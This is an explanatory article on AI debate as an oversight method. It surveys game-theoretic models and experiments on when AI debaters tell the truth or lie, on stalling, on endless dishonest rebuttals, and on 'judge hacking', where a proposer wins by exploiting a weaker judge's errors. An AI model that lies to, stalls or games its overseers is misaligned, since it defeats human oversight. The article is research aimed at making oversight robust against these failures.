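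They also suggest that people already judge replies this way. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday, and the opponent has just quoted Tuesday's. The students could reply with Wednesday's report or Thursday's, which were equally favourable to their side. About 69% chose Wednesday's. Skipping a day would look like an admission that Wednesday's report was unfavourable to their side.

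The advantage of speaking in turn depends on the judge being able to follow a complicated rule. Suppose the facts concern five cities, two in the Far East and three elsewhere, and the judge can remember only this grouping. The judge makes 7 mistakes if debater 2 must answer debater 1's city with another from the same group, but only 4 if there is just one speaker, who must name two cities from the same group.

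The errors also depend on the rule that debaters may state only facts they can prove. If debater 1 could claim that three particular facts were in its favour, and debater 2 could win by disproving one of them, the judge would never be wrong and would need to check only one fact. The prime-counting debate works the same way.

### Two debaters or three

Irving and colleagues briefly considered debates with more participants. Each statement could come from a new AI system, which would have no reason to defend an earlier speaker's mistake. But equilibria are harder to compute with more than two players, and in 2018 the most impressive results from self-play came from two-player games.

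Sornwanee predicts how the answer depends on the number of debaters. The debaters in this model are superintelligent: they know the correct answer and can find evidence for any claim. The debate has four steps:

1. The debaters answer one after another, and each hears the earlier answers.
2. If they all agree, there is no debate. The judge must accept their answer and picks one of them at random as the winner.
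3. If they disagree, they debate for T rounds. In every round, each debater presents one piece of evidence for its own answer.
4. The judge accepts whichever of the offered answers now seems likeliest and picks a winner at random from the debaters who gave it.

A debater receives 1 for winning, plus ε if the judge reaches the correct answer. The debater slightly prefers the judge to be right if ε is positive and wrong if ε is negative.

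The judge keeps a score for each answer, starting at the logarithm of the answer's prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before the debate. A piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one. If λ is positive, the truth is easier to support than a falsehood. λ can also be negative, because some truths may have little evidence in their favour. In the model, λ and ε are both small. With n debaters, λ lies between −1/n and 1/n, and ε between −1/n² and 1/n².

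To see how the model works, first suppose that the debate is long enough for the evidence to outweigh the judge's prior.

**Two debaters.** Let λ be positive. If Alice and Bob disagree, they present equal amounts of evidence, but the true answer gains λ on the false one in every round and eventually wins. Bob answers second, and his payoffs are:

| Alice's answer | Bob tells the truth | Bob lies |
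|---|---|---|
| True | ½ + ε | ε |
| False | 1 + ε | ½ |

Since ε lies between −¼ and ¼, in both rows Bob does better by telling the truth. Alice can foresee this. She gets ½ + ε if she tells the truth and only ε if she lies, because Bob will contradict her and win. So both tell the truth, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

If λ is negative, the false answer wins every disagreement. When Alice tells the truth, Bob gets 1 by lying and ½ + ε by agreeing. When she lies, he gets ½ by agreeing and 0 by telling the truth. He lies either way, so Alice lies too, even if both slightly prefer the judge to be right.

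If a third debater, Carol, joins and answers last, any disagreement has two debaters presenting evidence for one answer and one debater presenting evidence for the other. The majority's answer gains about 2 points a round and the minority's about 1. λ is too small to make up the difference, so the majority wins whether or not its answer is true.

If Alice and Bob agree, Carol joins them, because that gives her a one-in-three chance of winning instead of none. If they disagree, she decides which answer wins. She has a 50% chance of being the winner whichever side she joins, so her choice depends only on ε. The true answer is worth ½ + ε to her, compared with ½ for the false one.

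Suppose that ε is negative, so Carol joins whichever of the two has lied. Bob knows this:

- If Alice has told the truth, Bob gets ⅓ + ε by agreeing. If he lies, Carol joins him and he gets ½.
- If Alice has lied, Bob gets ⅓ by agreeing. If he tells the truth, Carol joins Alice and he gets nothing.

Bob and Carol lie in both cases. If Alice told the truth, she would be the only one doing so, so she lies too. All three give the false answer, even though the truth is easier to support.

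If ε is positive, Carol joins whichever of the two has told the truth, and the same reasoning leads all three to the true answer. Only the sign of ε matters, so a value of −0.001 produces the false answer every time and 0.001 produces the true one. If ε is exactly zero, Carol doesn't care which side she joins, and unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood are both subgame perfect equilibria.

Sornwanee proves two theorems that extend this pattern to any number of debaters. The first covers a positive λ with a negative ε: even numbers of debaters tell the truth, and odd numbers lie. The second covers the opposite signs and has the opposite result. The argument for even numbers never uses the sign of ε, and the argument for odd numbers never uses λ, so the other two combinations follow as well:

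| | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|
| λ > 0, ε > 0 | True | True |
| λ > 0, ε < 0 | True | False |
| λ < 0, ε > 0 | False | True |
| λ < 0, ε < 0 | False | False |

An even number of AIs is better for oversight because the outcome then depends on whether the truth is easier to support than a falsehood. This is close to the original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and researchers can at least test it on questions with known answers. With an odd number, the outcome depends on whether the AIs prefer a correct judgment, and debate is supposed to work without assuming that they do.

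Answering in turn also matters more with three debaters than with two. When two debaters answer simultaneously and λ is positive, truth is still the better answer for each, whatever the other says. With three, unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood are both Nash equilibria for either sign of ε, because a debater who alone switches answers is sure to lose. A simultaneous debate among three is therefore not truth-promoting, even when all of them would prefer the judge to be right.

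### How long the two debaters must be able to argue

These results require the debate to be long enough to overcome the judge's prior. Sornwanee gives a sufficient number of rounds:

T > (ln p_max − ln p_min) / |λ|

Here p_max and p_min are the prior probabilities of the most likely and least likely answers. Suppose one answer has a prior of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and λ = 0.1. The logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303, which differ by 2.197. Dividing by 0.1 gives 21.97, so the debate needs 22 rounds.

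The hard case is when the unlikely answer is true. That answer starts 2.197 points behind and gains 0.1 points per round. After 21 rounds of disagreement, the judge would give it a 48% chance of being right and reject it. After 22 rounds, the judge would give it just over 50% and accept it.

If the rules allow only 21 rounds, Alice and Bob both back the likelier falsehood. If Alice told the truth, Bob would be certain to win by contradicting her. If she lies, he has a 50% chance of winning if he agrees with her and no chance if he tells the truth. So Bob lies whatever Alice does, and Alice lies because she would lose if she told the truth.

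With fewer than 22 rounds, both debaters give the answer that already seemed likeliest, whether or not it is true. If the priors are accurate, the judge is then right on 90% of questions, as often as without any debaters. With 22 rounds, the judge is right every time.

In both cases, Alice and Bob agree immediately and present no evidence. The 22 rounds only determine what would happen if they disagreed, so the judge cannot tell from the transcript whether the permitted debate was long enough.

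The required length grows slowly as the judge starts out more confident. Priors of 0.99 and 0.01 require 46 rounds. The length grows much faster as the truth's advantage shrinks. With the original priors and λ = 0.01, the debate needs 220 rounds.

Three debaters need far fewer rounds than the formula implies, because two of them together can outweigh the judge's prior. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 0.1, a majority always wins after three rounds. This helps if ε is positive, but if ε is negative, the judge gets every question wrong, including the 90% it would have got right alone.

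### Changing the judge and the choice of answers

Odd and even numbers of debaters lead to different results because the judge is swayed by how much evidence each answer gets. Each debater presents evidence in every round, so an answer with two supporters gets twice as much as an answer with one. The judge also has what Sornwanee calls selection neglect, which means it treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it to persuade. A shopper with selection neglect would be more impressed by ten good reviews than by five, even if the seller had picked them all.

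The problem goes away if the rules give each answer, rather than each debater, one piece of evidence per round. If λ is positive and the debate is long enough, the true answer then wins whenever anyone gives it. Carol does better by telling the truth whatever Alice and Bob have said, and all three tell the truth whether ε is positive or negative.

A judge who understood the model wouldn't need 22 rounds either. Evidence for the truth always adds 1.1 points and evidence for a falsehood always adds 1, so one round of disagreement would reveal the correct answer. The judge in the model registers this difference but doesn't infer the answer from it. Real arguments don't have such precise strengths, but the threshold is still a prediction about a naive judge.

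The rule that the judge must choose from the offered answers also matters, most clearly when a single AI system presents one piece of evidence. If the truth has a prior of 0.1, the evidence raises its score to −1.20, but the falsehood scores −0.11 with no evidence at all. A judge who can choose freely picks the falsehood, so an AI system whose goal is to have its answer accepted will give the falsehood too. If the judge must accept whatever the system says, the system gains nothing by matching its answer to the judge's prior. The outcome then depends on ε, as it does with any other odd number of debaters.

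Removing this rule undermines the result for two debaters. Suppose λ is positive, 22 rounds are available, and the unlikely answer is true. If Alice and Bob both tell the truth, there is no debate, so the judge hears no evidence and picks the likelier, false answer, which neither of them offered. Bob could prevent this by lying, which would start a debate that Alice would win. He cannot win either way, so he lies if ε is positive and agrees with her if it is negative, in which case the judge gets the answer wrong.

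The theorems cover only questions with two possible answers. In worked cases with two and three debaters, adding a third possible answer doesn't change the predictions about when the judge ends up with the truth. However, open-ended questions have many possible answers, and the correct one may seem very unlikely at first. If the truth has a prior of one in a million and the judge's favourite answer has a prior of one half, two debaters with λ = 0.1 need 132 rounds.

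The model also uses the same λ and ε for every question, although Sornwanee notes that both could vary with the correct answer. If λ is positive for most questions and negative for a few, two debaters will tell the truth on most questions and lie on the rest. The judge could not tell from the answers alone which ones were lies.

### Speaking order in experiments

Experiments with language models have found advantages for both the first and the last speaker, depending on the format. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that speaking second helps in a competitive debate. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. When they spoke in turn, the second debater could answer the first in every round and had the last word. The second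 debater won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six pairings. This matches the second mover's advantage on MNIST. However, the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order made the judge less accurate.

Part of an order effect may come from where an argument appears on the page. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, guarded against both this and the advantage of replying by having the debaters write simultaneously and using every debate in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't work when debaters speak in turn, because a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers.

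Speaking first can also have an effect that fades during the discussion. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral AI agent. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents started out further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were much the same regardless of who had spoken first.

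The clearest evidence of a lasting first-speaker effect comes from agents that are trying to agree. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The models answered 798 multiple-choice questions, speaking in turn for four rounds, and the majority's final answer counted as the group's. There was no judge and no reward for winning. Each agent had instructions to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and update its answer.

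Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the stronger and weaker models gave different answers when working alone and the group chose one of those two answers. Across ten combinations of models, the group adopted the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Speaking order affected accuracy much less. The groups were right 68.8% of the time with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last, compared with 62.3% for the stronger model alone.

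In one example, the question was how engineers choose the dimensions of a shaft key, a small metal part that locks a wheel to its shaft. Working alone, the stronger model correctly answered "the diameter of the shaft". In the group, after both weaker models answered "the thickness of the key", it immediately gave the same answer and never mentioned the diameter. The design cannot separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of facing two agents who already agree. Carol also joins two debaters who agree, but she does so to share in their win, whereas these models treat the other answers as evidence.

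Debaters who are competing to win have less reason to concede. Xu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told some agents to challenge the others' reasoning and change their own answers only if they saw strong counter-evidence. Giving this instruction to the stronger model when it spoke last raised its influence to 68.4% and the group's accuracy to 68.1%. Accuracy fell to 64.0% when the two weaker models received the instruction instead.

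## How does the number of replies change who wins?

When the truth is easier to support than a falsehood, the two debaters in Sornwanee's model argue for the more likely answer if the debate is too short and tell the truth if it is long enough. Length has a less orderly effect in Kovařík and Carey's 2019 model, where adding one statement can change which debater wins and adding another can change the winner back.

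### Answering and arguing as separate games

Kovařík and Carey split a debate into an answering phase, in which both debaters choose their answers simultaneously, and an argumentation phase, in which they take turns making statements. Both know the true state of the world and hear everything the other says, so the argumentation phase is a zero-sum game with perfect information, like chess. Backward induction solves it and gives a value for every pair of answers.

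Debaters who can foresee those values can choose their answers without thinking about individual arguments. The answering phase becomes a table with a row for each answer Alice could give, a column for each answer Bob could give, and the value of the resulting argument in each cell. If a coin toss decides who argues first, the table is symmetric, so swapping the two answers swaps the payoffs.

Kovařík and Carey study a simple version of this framework, called feature debate, to get predictions from it. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Each statement reveals one feature, and each debater makes N statements in a debate of N rounds. Debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature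 per debate.

The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the judge's final belief minus its own.

### A light with three switches

Here is a small feature debate with invented numbers. Three switches control a hallway light, which is on when an odd number of them are up. The judge can't see the light, but knows that each switch is up 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three are up, so the light is on. Alice says it is on and Bob says it is off. In each statement, a debater either shows the judge one switch or mentions something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wall.

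The judge starts out 24.4% confident that the light is on. This is the chance that exactly one switch is up (24.3%) plus the chance that all three are (0.1%). Seeing one raised switch raises the judge's confidence to 82%, because the light is on unless exactly one of the other two is up. After the judge sees two raised switches, confidence falls to 10%, because the light is on only if the last one is up too. Seeing all three raised takes it to 100%.

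Suppose Alice speaks first. If the rules allow only one statement, she shows a switch and wins. If they allow two, Bob wins by copying Alice's move, either showing another switch or saying something irrelevant. If they allow three, Alice speaks last and wins. The judge has seen at most two switches by then, and Alice can either show one more or say something irrelevant, whichever favours her.

The table shows who wins longer debates when both debaters play as well as they can, and the judge's final confidence that the light is on.

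| Statements in total | Alice speaks first | Bob speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice wins (82%) | Bob wins (24%) |
| 2 | Bob wins (24%) | Alice wins (82%) |
| 3 | Alice wins (82%) | Bob wins (10%) |
| 4 | Bob wins (10%) | Alice wins (82%) |
| 5 | Alice wins (100%) | Bob wins (10%) |
| 6 | Alice wins (100%) | Alice wins (100%) |

With up to five statements, the last speaker always wins. With six, Alice has three statements, so she can show every switch and Bob can't stop her.

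If the debaters can choose any answer from 0 to 1, the judge in a one-round debate ends at 0.82 when the debater with the higher answer speaks last, and at 0.244 when the other one does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between these two limits, so the true answer, 1, is not optimal. Against an opponent who answers 0.5, a debater who answers 1 scores 0.14 when speaking last and −0.50 when speaking first, so the honest debater loses by 0.18 on average.

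A second round widens the range of optimal answers to between 0.10 and 0.82 and raises the largest possible error from 0.756 to 0.90. A third round reduces that error to zero.

This failure is rare if the judge's beliefs are accurate, since all three switches are up only one time in a thousand. Suppose Alice and Bob again defend "on" and "off", with one statement each in random order. The truthful side wins whenever at most one switch is up, and the last speaker wins otherwise. The truth therefore wins 98.6% of debates. A judge who heard no debate would always guess "off" and be right 75.6% of the time. But if each switch is actually up half the time and the judge still believes the chance is 10%, the truth wins only 75% of debates. Kovařík and Carey similarly warn that behaviour they find in unlikely worlds might become normal with a biased judge.

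### How many rounds are enough?

A feature debate is truth-promoting, meaning that equilibrium play always gives the correct answer, if it has at least as many rounds as there are relevant features. Either debater can then reveal all of them alone. Kovařík and Carey show that with one round too few, the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible, and that for some questions the error averages ½ across all worlds.

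The light is an example of an "unstable debate". If there are 100 switches, all up, and the judge thinks each is up only one time in a thousand, the judge will be more than 90% confident after seeing each switch but will change sides every time. If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down, confidence stays at 50% until the last switch is known. In a debate too short for either debater to show every switch, both then answer 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whether the light is on or off.

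Other questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a machine has passed all 20 of its safety checks, and the judge initially gives each check a 50% chance of having failed. Alice needs 20 statements to prove that the machine passed everything, while Bob only has to avoid helping her. In a ten-round debate, she can show ten passes, but the judge will then see only a 1 in 1,024 chance that the machine passed the other ten checks.

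A debater can also stall. In the contract debate, Bob might cite a clause that suspends the tenant's right to leave while the landlord has an unpaid loan, and show that the landlord has one. Alice must then use a statement to cite another clause, which exempts private homes. The judge had considered both clauses too unlikely to matter, so Bob has used up one of Alice's statements without changing the correct answer. If Alice needs three statements to make her case, and Bob can raise five problems that each take four statements to answer, she needs 23 statements and he needs five.

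Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting unreliable debates by reversing the speaking order. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In a two-round debate about the light, reversing the order changes the judge's final belief by 0.72, so the worst error must be at least 0.36. But a small change doesn't show that a debate is reliable. In the ten-round debate about the machine, reversing the order changes nothing, and the judge still ends up almost certain of the wrong answer.

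Length has a simpler effect when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each argument then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, its strength, whatever else the judge has heard. Both debaters use their strongest arguments, and the speaking order makes no difference. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that a used car is reliable. Alice has four arguments that it is, each of strength 1, and Bob has two that it isn't, with strengths of 1.5 and 0.2.

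| Rounds | Alice's total | Bob's total | Judge's confidence that the car is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 57% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 79% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.7 | 91% |

The winner changes only once. In the answering phase, both debaters predict the judge's final belief, so in a one-round debate both say 38%, although all the evidence supports 91%. If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can safely stop early once the losing side couldn't catch up even if all its remaining arguments were as strong as its latest one.

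Kovařík and Carey also prove a guarantee for questions that depend on infinitely many features, if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. In this version, each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the answers in different worlds differ by at most L, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. This limit is about 3% of L after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100.

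Extra rounds have had mixed effects in experiments with language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that weaker judges became less accurate after two rounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one.

Feature debates need so many rounds partly because the debaters can't summarise. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Alice could commit to a total for a whole range at once. If she could similarly claim that all three switches are up, Bob would have to name one that is down, and the judge would check it. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate. But they shorten the debate only if Bob has to answer them, since he may prefer to talk about something else.

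### Always another reply

Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts from the hope that whenever an argument is bad, someone can explain why to a person. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. A defeater may itself be misleading, so the hope has to cover defeaters of defeaters too. But even if every bad argument has an honest defeater, a good argument may have a dishonest one that sounds just as convincing.

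A debater who ought to lose then has no reason to stop, because conceding guarantees defeat and replying might give an even chance of having the last word. The debate about the light would work the same way at every length if there were always another switch.

In Demski's example, an honest debater says that 2 + 2 is 4, because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The opponent doesn't dispute any of these steps, but says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the honest debater objects to 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can defend it by saying that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. Each claim would follow if the next one were true, and the opponent never runs out of claims. If the honest debater asks how long this will take, the opponent can name a huge number or avoid the question.

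In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the outcome depends on whether arguments end. If they end before the debate does, the honest debater eventually makes a statement with no convincing reply. Honesty then always wins, and it is the only equilibrium even under ordinary zero-sum rules. If most arguments end but some never do, honesty is usually the better strategy, but a dishonest one can sometimes do equally well.

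Shah argued that if every argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. The debaters can see only that they may make statements and that each statement has an answer. Nothing in the game separates honest statements from dishonest ones, so for any honest strategy there is an equally good one that is sometimes dishonest. Pure cheap talk fails for much the same reason. Demski accepted this point and added a note to the essay saying that a judge in this situation cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

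### Paying debaters to concede

Before making that concession, Demski had proposed non-zero-sum payoffs to solve the last-word problem. The judge scores each reply as it arrives, assuming that nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0. The debate may end at random after any turn.

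In Demski's illustration, a person asks what to do with $100. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. A second system objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second system concedes, and both finish with a score of −1.

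The penalty for being refuted is 2 points because a liar might get the last word. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the debate ends right after a false reply, and that the opponent will otherwise refute it. With a 1-point penalty, the lie would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so lying would be better than conceding. With a 2-point penalty, it earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points. Scores add up over the debate, so a debater who has already lied still does better to stop.

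However, the same penalty can deter honest criticism, as Shah pointed out. Suppose Alice lies, and Bob knows an honest reply that she has a 60% chance of defeating with another lie. Ignoring any later replies, Bob expects 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 points from speaking up, so he concedes and the lie stands. With a 1-point penalty, he would expect 0.4 points and would speak. Demski's rule rewards honest replies only if the chance of a successful false answer is below 50%, which Demski called "a pretty high bar".

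Kovařík had already argued, in a passage that Demski quotes, that payoffs should remain fully adversarial. Pointing out a fatal flaw might raise a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but may do better to keep quiet if confusion makes both debaters lose. Demski's rule creates a similar shared interest in silence, because each successful reply lowers the debaters' combined score by 1.

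Demski saw two advantages in the rule. Training could reward each statement based on the judge's reaction to it and to the next reply, which gives debaters less reason to plan many moves ahead. Developers could also punish any lie they could detect inside a model, because neither debater has to lie. Demski thought this punishment would disrupt a zero-sum debate, where one side is supposed to defend a falsehood. But that objection doesn't apply to the 2018 protocol, which assigns no sides.

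By the end of the exchange, Demski thought the scoring rule would be useful only in rather strange circumstances. It can't guarantee honesty if convincing lies always exist, and it isn't needed if they don't, because zero-sum payoffs already work. The rule could still help if such lies exist but are harder to find than honest replies, so that debaters learn honesty first and never discover how to lie well. This is a claim about training rather than equilibrium, and Demski doubted that anyone could easily become confident in it. Another commenter doubted it because explaining a mistake often takes longer than making one.

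### What makes an argument end

Limiting the number of replies doesn't solve the last-word problem by itself, since it may only settle who speaks last. A limit helps only if each reply also narrows the dispute towards something the judge can check. The replies in the prime-counting debate do this, but in the 2 + 2 example the dishonest debater's sums get larger and never reach a simple case.

Shah describes how an honest debater wins when the narrowing works. Alice supports her answer with a few sub-claims. Bob must dispute one of them or concede. She supports the disputed claim in the same way, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge can verify. Alice always wins if four conditions hold:

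- Her argument has a finite number of levels, and the debate is long enough to reach the bottom.
- She can find the whole argument.
- The judge can check the claims at the bottom, and never accepts a false conclusion when the sub-claims are true.
- Bob has to dispute one of her claims, and can't start an argument of his own.

The 2 + 2 example breaks the last condition. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports the same problem from 2019 work at OpenAI on debates between people. In free-form debates about physics puzzles, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions. In one about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would change if the iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and then posed a new question.

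The OpenAI team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters simultaneously give an argument of two to four claims, then simultaneously object to parts of each other's arguments. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections it receives. The next round is about a single challenged objection, and this continues until nobody challenges an objection or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge decides who wins the final round, and that debater wins the debate. The simultaneous moves also address the team's concern that speaking first or last might be an advantage.

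Demski objected that a dishonest debater could still build its own endless argument and steer the debate into it. Shah proposed exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would double the work. One of the researchers behind the rules replied that an answer with an argument that ends within the depth limit will beat any answer that needs a deeper one. Endless arguments are then a danger only if the true answer has no argument that fits within the limit. The researcher added that cross-examination could remove this restriction for debaters with unlimited computing power, since the opponent could then point to a part of the argument that never ends.

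The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the judge's reading time sets rules that guarantee the debate ends. In one of its protocols, the debaters trace a disputed result backwards through a circuit of logic gates. At each gate, one of them points to the input that supports its side. The debate ends when they reach a piece of the original data that the judge can read, which takes at most as many steps as the circuit has layers.

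The paper also proves that a judge who reads ℓ bits never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds, or 1,024 rounds for ten bits. Across all possible debates, the judge's verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ different bits, so the debaters can leave out any round that contains none of them. An honest debater imagines some move by the opponent in each missing round and follows the same winning strategy.

Some true answers have no supporting argument of any length. Demski's example is what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. Even if Plato ate fish, no debater could show this today, however many replies the rules allowed. Shah thought the honest answer in such cases is that nobody can tell from the available information, and that an opponent who claims otherwise will fail when challenged to give a better answer.

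## What changes when responses are resampled or the whole game is repeated?

In the models described so far, debaters choose their best available moves. But a language model's arguments vary from one response to the next, and many fall short of its best. One remedy is best-of-N sampling, in which a debater generates N responses for a turn and submits the one the judge scores highest. Another is to hold many debates and let the debaters adapt from one to the next. Adapting can bring play closer to an equilibrium, but it also lets debaters reward or punish each other for what they did in earlier debates.

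### Resampling every turn

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by Gould and colleagues at the AI safety research group Arcadia Alignment, uses best-of-N to estimate what training on debate would reward, without training any models. A proposer answers a question, and a critic must argue that the answer is wrong, even when it is right. In the longest version, the proposer then writes a rebuttal. The judge replies "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "yes" is used as the proposer's chance of winning.

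For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost around $500 per question. The procedure then works backwards from the last turn:

1. For each critique, favour the rebuttals that give the proposer the best chance of winning.
2. For each solution, favour the critiques that give the proposer the worst chance.
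3. Among the solutions, favour those whose chances hold up best.
4. Calculate how often the selected solution is correct.

"Favour" has an exact meaning here. Rank the N responses in a pool from 1 (worst for the debater who is choosing) to N (best). Draw n of them at random, putting each one back after drawing it, and keep the best. The response with rank r is then selected with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

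The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. All responses are equally likely when n = 1, and almost all the probability shifts to the best one as n grows. The team can use the formula to strengthen either debater separately without generating new responses.

Earlier best-of-N debate experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues measured how often the judge was right. The Arcadia study measures how often the proposer is right, which is what matters if debate is used as a training signal. A judge who makes many mistakes can still improve the proposer if correct solutions tend to get higher scores.

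### A small tree

An invented example shows how this works. It has three solutions, of which only B is correct, and two critiques of each. The numbers are the judge's probability that the solution is correct.

| Solution | No critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, but polished) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
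| B (right) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| C (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By the formula, a best-of-2 critic uses its more damaging critique 75% of the time, so Solution A scores 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.35.

A proposer that submits a random solution is right a third of the time. Without a critic, the correct solution, B, ranks second to A, so a best-of-10 proposer submits A 98% of the time and is right less than 2% of the time. This is judge hacking, in which the proposer wins more often by exploiting the judge's errors, without being right more often. With an average critic, B ranks first, and the same proposer is right 98% of the time.

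Strengthening the critic lowers every score in the table but leaves B on top, so the proposer's accuracy doesn't change. A stronger critic affects accuracy only when it changes the ranking. If the two critiques had left A at 0.90 and 0.50, A would have scored 0.70 to B's 0.65 against the average critic, but 0.60 to B's 0.625 against the best-of-2 critic. A persuasive false critique of B could instead move A ahead when the critic gets stronger.

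### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step). To leave room for improvement, the team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right in one to four of eight attempts. All the tasks have checkable answers, but the judge had to decide by reading.

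| Task | Proposer optimised against the judge alone | Effect of adding a critique | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Wins more, but is right less often | Counters the judge hacking | Raises accuracy further |
| ARC puzzles | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Raises accuracy | Raises accuracy further |
| Lean proofs | Judge hacking | Counters the judge hacking | Lowers accuracy while the proposer wins more |

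Debate also gives the judge more text and uses more computation, which might explain the gains. To test this, the Arcadia Alignment team gave a proposer without a critic as much extra thinking as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on code and ARC puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean. On the code problems, letting the judge reason before deciding raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise made little difference. The broad pattern also held on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time.

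Rebuttals may matter less in other settings. On code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing rebuttals left the judge's scores essentially unchanged. The study measured the judge's verdicts and didn't optimise the debaters.

### Did a stronger critic help?

Irving and colleagues expected each debater to get better because its opponent does. The Arcadia results give little support for this. Once the protocol included a critique turn, replacing an ordinary critic with a best-of-10 critic made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Optimising the rebuttals made almost no difference either. On the code problems, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly when there was also a rebuttal and the proposer was strongly optimised, but the effect was within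 the margin of error.

The ordinary critic (n = 1) was a strong baseline because the procedure scores each solution by averaging the judge's verdicts over all 50 of its critiques. In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging one had a minimal effect except on code with rebuttals. The null result therefore doesn't mean that one critique is as good as 50.

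The average also hides differences between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten code problems, where the easiest way to convince the judge was to find an input on which the program failed. One program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In one critique, the critic tested the formula on several small networks and found no mismatch, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. In a stronger critique, the critic asserted that the answer for a star with two arms of length 1 is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the proposer's chance fell to zero.

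The correct answer for that network is 5. The first step reaches one end, and each two-step trip after that has an even chance of reaching the other end, which adds four steps on average. The critique correctly said that the formula fails but gave the wrong number. The judge, which had to answer in one word, reached the correct verdict with the help of this false calculation. On another problem, the critic suspected that the program's search method could miss the best answer, but every example the critic tried gave the right result. Optimising the critic lowered accuracy on that problem.

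The experiment had little power to detect a small benefit. A weak critic can barely change the ranking of solutions, while a heavily optimised one makes the estimates noisy because they depend on a few critiques. The team regards the question as open and suggests that a stronger critic may be worth having only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so a critic would sometimes announce several flaws, realise they weren't flaws, and then find a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

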